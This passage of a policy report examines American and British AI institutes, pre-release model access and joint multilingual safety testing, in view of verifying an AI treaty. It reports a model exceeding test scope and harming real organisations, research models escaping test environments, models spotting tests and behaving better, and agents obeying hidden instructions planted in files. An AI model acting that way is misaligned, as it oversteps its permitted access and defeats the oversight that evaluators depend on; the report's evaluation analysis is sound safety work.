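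The centre also stopped publishing its research, including reports on the safety of certain AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose systems the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money and support, so at least one tested company apparently did not think the centre was too powerful.

The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press. With AI models, the public and other governments now depend on the developers' own accounts and whatever the centre's staff say in private. NIST's November guidance shows that the centre still publishes some work, but the guidance covers how to run a test, not what the centre's tests found. A treaty partner would need both the method and the result to repeat a test and check whether the two countries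 agreed.

The Associated Press also reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. The public does not know which office is involved, or whether it can change the centre's findings or only hears about them first.

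### The British institute's money and work

The British government has funded its institute more generously. If $10 million is an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, the institute has about $80 million a year. The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is growing quickly. It also reports substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models.

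The institute's stated mission still includes the risks that a treaty on superintelligence would address. It evaluates risks to national security and public safety, and also works on safeguards, alignment (how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend) and control (how to prevent a model from doing harm even if alignment has failed). A body concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have little reason to fund alignment or control research.

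The institute's published work is also broader than its new name suggests. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. Ministers had named both manipulation and bias as social risks in the founding paper, and the institute still studies manipulation but has dropped bias. It has also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind to expand their joint research.

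In another study, the institute followed Kyle's instruction to test open models by comparing the hacking skills of leading open and closed models. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is useful to treaty designers because if a treaty restrained only the leading closed developers, others could publish models with similar hacking skills within about half a year, and no government could recall a model once people had downloaded it.

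Britain's institute has also had a gap in leadership, with Beaumont serving only as interim director in December 2025. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in October, says the institute keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If ministers gave UK AISI the power to block a release, companies might become less willing to give it early access unless the law also required them to cooperate.

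### Did the changes remove the risks a treaty would address?

Some observers think that the renamings changed the institutes' purpose. A month after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming reflected a deliberate shift in the government's priorities, from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Such a shift would be especially bad for a treaty, because most treaty-based plans are meant to keep competition from pushing developers to build systems that no one can control, and the American institute now has the job of helping its side compete.

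Others see continuity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). On this view, security was the argument that could keep such a body alive under a government hostile to AI regulation. Lutnick had complained in his announcement about "censorship and regulations" and could plausibly have closed an institute he associated with either, while testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons was much easier to defend.

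No one can know whether the American institute would have closed under its old name. But the continuity argument fits the rest of the evidence on weapons and hacking. Both governments kept these risks at the centre of their institutes' work, and the work they dropped, such as on bias and authenticating AI-generated content, would contribute little to a treaty on advanced AI.

Britain's institute still works on loss of control, as Kyle's letter and the institute's research on alignment and control show. The American centre's 2025 task list omits the subject, and because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its staff study it anyway. Loss of control now belongs on that list even under Lutnick's standard of demonstrable risk. The Associated Press reported that Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026 after alarming reports of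 AI systems eluding their makers' control. The companies' pact is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. That task would suit CAISI well and give it useful practice as a verifier.

### Would closeness to the White House help?

Critics of the reported White House arrangement fear that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others argued that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

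This second argument deserves some weight because the centre works by consent, so its influence depends partly on who backs its requests. A developer might ignore a small office inside a standards agency but would hesitate to ignore the president's staff. By November, however, there was no sign of extra funding, and the centre's budget was the same as two years earlier.

How independent an institute must be depends on the treaty's design. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which a pause depends on the institutes' findings. If the White House could delay or soften CAISI's findings, it would in effect control whether the treaty restrained American companies. MIRI's draft is less vulnerable, because if China does its own checking, it doesn't have to rely on an American verifier being independent of the president.

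China would probably distrust an American institute's results even if the White House never saw them first. Allies are less able than China to check American developers themselves and have more reason to accept CAISI's word, so they would lose more if its findings became political. Independence also matters to American companies, which would be foolish to share sensitive details with a testing body if they thought the White House might use the results to favour a competitor.

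UK AISI isn't independent of ministers either. It is a directorate of the technology department, and Kyle could simply instruct it to test open models. On the day he renamed it, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and make scientific discoveries, and said it would seek similar deals with other leading companies. The same department was seeking deals with companies whose models its institute was supposed to test. UK AISI has continued to publish, but its freedom to do so relies on ministers' restraint, and a treaty partner would want a firmer guarantee.

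Legislation could provide some of this independence. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. A secretary could not abolish a centre required by statute, though he could abolish one he had created by announcement. Even with a statute, the White House could still choose the centre's director and read its findings first. To prevent that, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

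## Who gets to test models before release

Institutes can test open models without the developer's help, because anyone can download the weights. But the strongest models are closed, so before release even an institute with a secure budget and an independent director can't run one unless the company helps.

### How an institute obtains a model

Pre-release testing usually starts with a written agreement. In 2024 NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests, and they left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 the American government made agreements covering some of those developers (Google, Microsoft and xAI), according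 to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). UK AISI still depends on companies sharing models voluntarily and would need new legislation to compel them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

The company and the institute must then agree on how much access to the model the testers will have. The table lists the levels of access from shallowest to deepest.

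| Access | What the tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would | Whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability |
| Safeguards off | Question a version that no longer blocks dangerous requests | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Inner workings (white-box access) | Study the model's internal calculations, perhaps on the company's machines | Whether the company has other models |
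| Copy of the weights | Run and alter the model on the institute's own machines | Whether the company has other models |

Anthropic switched off its usual cyber safeguards when UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused, and the testers would have learned much less about how it behaves when it tries to hack. They asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

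Another argument for deeper access is that some models can tell a test from ordinary use. Such a model may behave better during a test, which would make a reassuring result unreliable. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so that they can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test.

A copy of the weights would give testers the most freedom, but it would also create a second copy that could be stolen. The companies' own copies may already be vulnerable. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

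Testers also need time and background information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get little of either, which makes their results less rigorous. An institute can run an automated hacking test thousands of times in a week. A trial of whether a model helps amateurs in a laboratory requires volunteers, equipment and a comparison group, and might take more than a month.

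After testing, the institute reports to the developer, which can strengthen the model's safeguards before release or ignore the advice. Under a voluntary agreement, other governments and the public have no right to see the report. The American centre has largely stopped publishing its findings. UK AISI published an account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026, but outsiders seldom learn this much. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz wrote that the results of tests on unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced what happened.

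### From joint tests to an American first look

Governments have already shared early access to models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested the biology, hacking and software development abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then of OpenAI's o1, before each model's release. They published their findings on Sonnet on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. Each government could compare its own results with the other's instead of relying on the other's summary. A treaty would need the same arrangement between countries that trust each other much less.

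By 2026 Washington wanted to go first. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers signals intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

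1. ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to the model.

Suppose a company finishes a covered model on 1 September and hands it over the same day. If the agencies take the full 30 days, an electricity company on the list of partners gets the model on 1 October, and the public gets it after that. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

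The US AI safety institute has almost no formal role in this. The lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The classified test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus, or that would resist its operators, would not be designated unless it was also good at cyberattacks. Most treaty-based plans are mainly concerned with loss of control, and treaty partners would learn little about that risk even from a perfectly run review under the order.

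The NSA also has wide discretion, since its director helps to set the threshold and then judges which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service worries that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition could be too narrow, or that the time for review could be too short.

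In early August a White House official said that the framework was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The claim that it was complete is also a little doubtful, because when officials went through the framework with more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August, those present discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle the details (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

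Officials told the companies that open models would be exempt for now, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Testers can still study these models after release, but by then a warning comes too late.

A company may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Events in June support her view. Mid-month, the Commerce Department imposed an export-control order on Anthropic, which withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported that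 this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* for CNN. Two unnamed people later told CNBC that the government was dictating who got early access to both companies' models. The White House still called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

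### How Britain lost its early access and regained it

The June order was also a warning to Britain, because it barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American officials feared that users could defeat Fable 5's safeguards and reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the officials' evidence showed only a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop almost every frontier release. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption for Britain. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that an unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

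On 9 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its new model. The company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement said that only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that the company was working with the government to extend access to others at home and abroad.

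On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). These sources are all anonymous, and the White House did not reply to questions from Politico or Bloomberg.

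The senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is reasonable, because anyone testing a model that finds flaws in widely used software can use it to find them, and a government may want to repair its own networks first. But the official also justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, said in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American agencies had already finished with that model, or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

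Anthropic appeared to comply, though it declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI's response is less clear, because it declined to comment to Bloomberg and UK AISI had at least received Astra. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the story to mean that UK AISI would not get these models for testing, but neither company answered his questions. The institute can still test a model as a customer once it is on general sale, but by then it can no longer warn the developer before release, and it can test the model with its safeguards off only if the company cooperates.

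The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied privately. According to Butcher, UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment. So the reversal, like the request, became public through the press, without a formal announcement.

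Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for longer. Kelly reported on 9 September that the institute did not have the model, so even if Anthropic supplied it on the day of the Telegraph's story, UK AISI had waited at least 32 days.

Executive Order 14409 could produce another delay without any special request. It gives American agencies up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order does not define those partners or mention foreign governments. If the White House counts UK AISI as a trusted partner, a company that follows the framework will give the institute access only after the American agencies' period ends.

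### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through the office. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the model complies with the law, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules.

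A British minister has nothing comparable. In October Narayan was preparing amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks, but the amendments would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to give UK AISI a model.

The EU's powers have limits that matter for a treaty. The powers come from control of a market, so they are weakest against a developer that does not sell in Europe. The Act exempts systems that a state uses only for military or national security purposes, and a government that secretly broke a treaty would probably do so in a military or intelligence laboratory. The Act also does not require the AI Office to test every powerful model before release.

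The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what "appropriate" means. A company could offer only the ordinary interface to an evaluator who expected to study the model's inner workings, and both could claim to be following the code.

An American export-control order would be a harder problem. If the US barred foreigners from a model and the EU demanded access to it, the company would have to disobey one of them or keep the model off the European market. Because the fine would make refusal expensive, the EU would have more bargaining power than Britain had in September, but it still would not get access to the model if the company obeyed the US.

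### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

If governments cannot rely on access to one another's companies, private testers might test the models instead. In September 2026 AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Butcher describes as self-regulation. Companies that regulate themselves can still hire outside auditors, but if they choose the auditor, they have a reason to avoid a strict one.

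Embedded evaluators would go further than a visiting auditor. They work inside the company for an outside organisation. In an open letter of 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked every frontier company to take them in. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what they think would make the arrangement credible:

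- Evaluators control their own reports. They have no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only for certain reasons, such as security or privacy.
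- Companies do not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
- Evaluators get the same systems, data and physical spaces as the company's own senior risk staff, and can talk to employees alone.

The last condition would be very valuable to a treaty verifier. Someone who works in the building, reads internal documents and talks informally with the engineers has a fair chance of learning about an undeclared training run, which no test of a submitted model would reveal.

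But the letter is about protecting evaluators from companies. Its conditions on retaliation would not help an evaluator if the host government withdrew their security clearance or classified their report. The signatories also see embedded evaluation as a complement to other kinds of outside oversight. Embedded evaluation could not easily replace a government institute, since some national security tests depend on secret knowledge.

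Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title. An evaluator might spend three months inside a company and still learn little if the company chose the questions or the model recognised the tests. Even a sound result would be of limited use to another government that could not see how the evaluator got it. The joint tests of 2024 did better because two governments with their own experts studied the same model and could challenge each other's findings. For a treaty, the best remedy would be for testers trusted by different parties to run agreed tests side by side.

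Better methods would still require access, and the objection does little to help decide who should have it. Until Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1, UK AISI could not have learned anything about that model by improving its methods.

### Access that the host state can suspend

In the September dispute, Britain wanted to test the models, and the companies had long been willing to let it. The companies' home government, a third party, was able to interrupt the arrangement with a request, and nobody had to cancel an agreement. The request was apparently not binding, but the companies had seen in June that the administration could also issue an order.

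Suppose Britain and the United States belonged to a treaty that limited what models could do, and an American company built a forbidden model with its government's approval. British testers might be the first outsiders able to prove it. But the White House could ask the company to withhold the model while American agencies secured their networks, the reason the official gave in September, and Britain would have no way to tell whether the delay was meant to hide a violation.

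If a host government could suspend inspections of data centres as easily as it suspended model testing, the delay would give it time for a very large violation. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 17 days, roughly 150 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Without their own access to the models, allies would have to trust the American institute's findings. The institute's staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

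Voluntary access is still useful when the host government wants the treaty to work. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or understate a model's capabilities. Foreign testers can help catch this, and the host has good reason to let them in. But voluntary access cannot verify the host's own compliance, because a host that is breaking the treaty will withdraw access.

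A treaty could narrow the gap by making access a duty of the state where the developer is based. It could require that state to admit testers from several parties on the same day, by a fixed deadline and with an agreed level of access. If the state missed the deadline, the other parties could treat the delay as a warning and respond, as MIRI's draft allows when a state blocks an inspection. The state could still refuse access, but it would have to do so openly and accept the consequences. The Network's members have no such duty to one another, and the reversal in October did not create one. The White House can still make the same request about the next model.

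## What the joint tests and shared guidance have achieved

Two governments with equal access to a model can still disagree about what it can do. The Network's members began addressing this problem shortly before their first meeting by running the same tests on the same models and finding out why their scores differed. They published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one. In 2026 the members concentrated on written guidance.

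### Three institutes test the same model

American, British and Singaporean testers carried out the first exercise in October and November 2024, so that the members would have real results to discuss in San Francisco. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers):

- GSM8K contains maths word problems for schoolchildren.
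- SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, so a model that makes one up loses marks.
- MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. Only the American team ran it.

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that the first two tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. This didn't matter much, because they wanted to learn how to test together. Scores for the same model on the same questions still differed more than one might expect.

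| Institute | Maths, first score | Maths, corrected score | Reading score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The gap in the maths scores came from the test software. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. When the teams shared their code and transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. A model can get a problem right and still lose the mark if it runs out of tokens halfway through its reasoning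 or writes its answer in a format the program doesn't recognise. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

In the reading test, the American team spent extra time improving its instructions, and its score was 9.4 points above the British team's. Evaluators use the term elicitation for adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. No team made a mistake, and each score was a fair measure of how the model performed with the instructions it got. But if a treaty had banned models that scored above 80 on this test, the American team would have reported a violation and the other two teams would not have.

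In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American testers had given it worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, and the members published a summary in February 2025. They tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Anyone verifying a treaty that required safeguards would need to check this, since an attacker can switch languages.

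*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full results. The tests used about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades in the languages they knew.

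On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English was not always the safest language, since its privacy scores were about 8 and 14 points below those of the best other language.

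The automated grader was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, one user had a lock of a man's hair, gave his name and address, and asked whether the hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and advised consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

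Human graders had difficulties too. Canadian staff translated the prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law. Although copyright matters little to a treaty on superintelligence, the institutes would have the same trouble with any test in which the right answer depends on national law, including the law on handling dangerous chemicals or pathogens.

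The exercise also tested hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that British testers ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on a non-public French benchmark. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on the prompts before they started, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

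AI companies have taken some notice of the language work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, links to the Network's report and makes the similar point that cultural differences can make the same answer harmless in one country and dangerous in another.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, took part in the third joint exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025. It tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest exercise the members had run.

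Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The testers simulated the agents' tools, so an agent that obeyed did no real harm.

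The larger agent behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one in only 23%. Even their best results in any language were below those for the weakest category in the previous exercise. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different models and tasks, but it suggests that safeguards that work in conversation may fail when a model can take actions.

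Some of the apparent safety was due to incompetence. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task and then failed to operate the tools. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following them. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A treaty verifier would therefore have to repeat a test that had reassuring results whenever a developer made a model more capable.

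Automated grading was also harder with agents. Two models acted as graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some disagreements were about what counted as failure. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people usually failed it, but some automated graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

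UK AISI led the other strand, on hacking. With the EU's AI Office and Australia, it ran two open models on the 40 Cybench challenges and on 79 easier ones from a benchmark called InterCode. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge. The testers then changed one condition at a time to find out which ones affected the score:

- The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one baseline, the models solved about 68% and 57% of InterCode but only about 11% and 8% of Cybench.
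- Temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, affected only one of them. Its average InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings.
- Doubling the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million achieved almost nothing. The models stopped making useful progress before they had used 1 million.
- Asking a model to reason in a particular way, or removing one of its tools, had no significant effect. The models usually found another way to do the same thing.

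(The summary of findings in the report swaps the two models when it describes the effect of temperature.)

Applying the result on tokens to current models would be a mistake. The two models tested in 2025 often repeated the same failed steps, and a better model might use more tokens to solve harder problems. Seah and colleagues give the same warning and advise testers to find the useful token limit for each evaluation before they begin.

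Faults in the tests also lowered some scores. The testers found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of the other's. One challenge gave the name of the file the models had to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, a network fault stopped an agent from downloading a file that opened normally in a browser. A stronger model might have worked around these problems, but a tester who looked only at the final score would have underestimated both models.

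### Who ran the tests

In all three exercises, the institutes that led them also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues examined the role of each of the ten members and found that eight had run a model in at least one exercise. They found no record of Canada or Kenya doing so.

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, for the third exercise. But Singapore ran them, and its instruments determined the scores. Canada, a much richer country, mostly translated, graded and analysed results. The records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. A treaty party in the same position could help with a test but might not be able to repeat it, so it would have to rely on the lead institute's score.

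The American absence from the third exercise is more awkward for a treaty, because American companies build many of the strongest models. The testers used a version of Cybench that the American centre had written, which saved them work, but nobody could compare American results on agents with those of the other members.

### What the members agree on

The members discussed what they had learned in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of eight points of agreement the following February. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, they think evaluators should:

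- decide what a test is for before they design or run it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose settings to match;
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
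- state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Most scientists would find little to object to in this list. It is still useful because members that have agreed to it can ask one another for the transcripts or error estimates behind a surprising result, though any member can refuse such a request.

The members also left open whether an evaluation must start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm, and what evaluators should do first when money and time are short. They did not settle how much evaluators should reveal, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model.

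By July 2026 several institutes had published papers on these questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises Singapore's paper, which covers testing whole systems and recommends realistic test environments, scoring by a mixture of fixed rules, AI models and people, and measuring how a system reached a result as well as whether it succeeded. Testing whole systems matters for capability limits because a model that seems harmless by itself may do much more with a web browser and a program that lets it keep working for hours.

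In its guidance on limited resources, the French institute advises evaluators to ask who will use the result, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision. It also advises them to start with a light test and go further only if it reveals something of concern. A treaty body with thousands of models to consider would have to work in roughly this way, though a light test could miss an ability that only careful elicitation brings out.

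*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), is the paper most relevant to a treaty. The Canadian institute argues for openness by default, including about an evaluator's conflicts of interest, but lists three things to withhold from the public: dangerous test material, such as questions about making weapons; methods for defeating safeguards; and part of any test set, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. It says evaluators could share more with developers and trusted bodies, and names the Network's members as possible recipients.

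This layered approach works well between allies, but rivals would each want to see the questions before accepting a result. Each would also worry that the other might learn about weapons from the questions or use them to prepare its models for the test. The Canadian paper suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a secret test set and perhaps provide artificial examples. That would somewhat reassure a cautious partner, but a suspicious one would probably ask to bring its own questions.

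### Guidance for outside testers

The members of the Network, whose current name is abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed their first shared guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models that their own organisation did not build. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) adds that these evaluators may work for governments or businesses.

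The American centre had drafted a longer document on much the same subject, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST took public comments on it until 31 March 2026. Its readers include developers and companies that use AI as well as outside testers. The Network's guidance, which comes from ten members, is based on this draft, even though the United States had missed the last joint exercise. The guidance refers to the draft throughout, uses its principles for designing a test, and adds detail on matters such as elicitation.

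Under NAAIMES, evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then choose a benchmark that measures it, checking that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard and that the model has probably not seen them in training.

The teams in the 2024 reading test disagreed about whether every model should be tested with the same prompts and settings. The members say that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that the prompts and settings used to produce the answers may differ. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so giving both the same prompt could be unfair to one of them if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.

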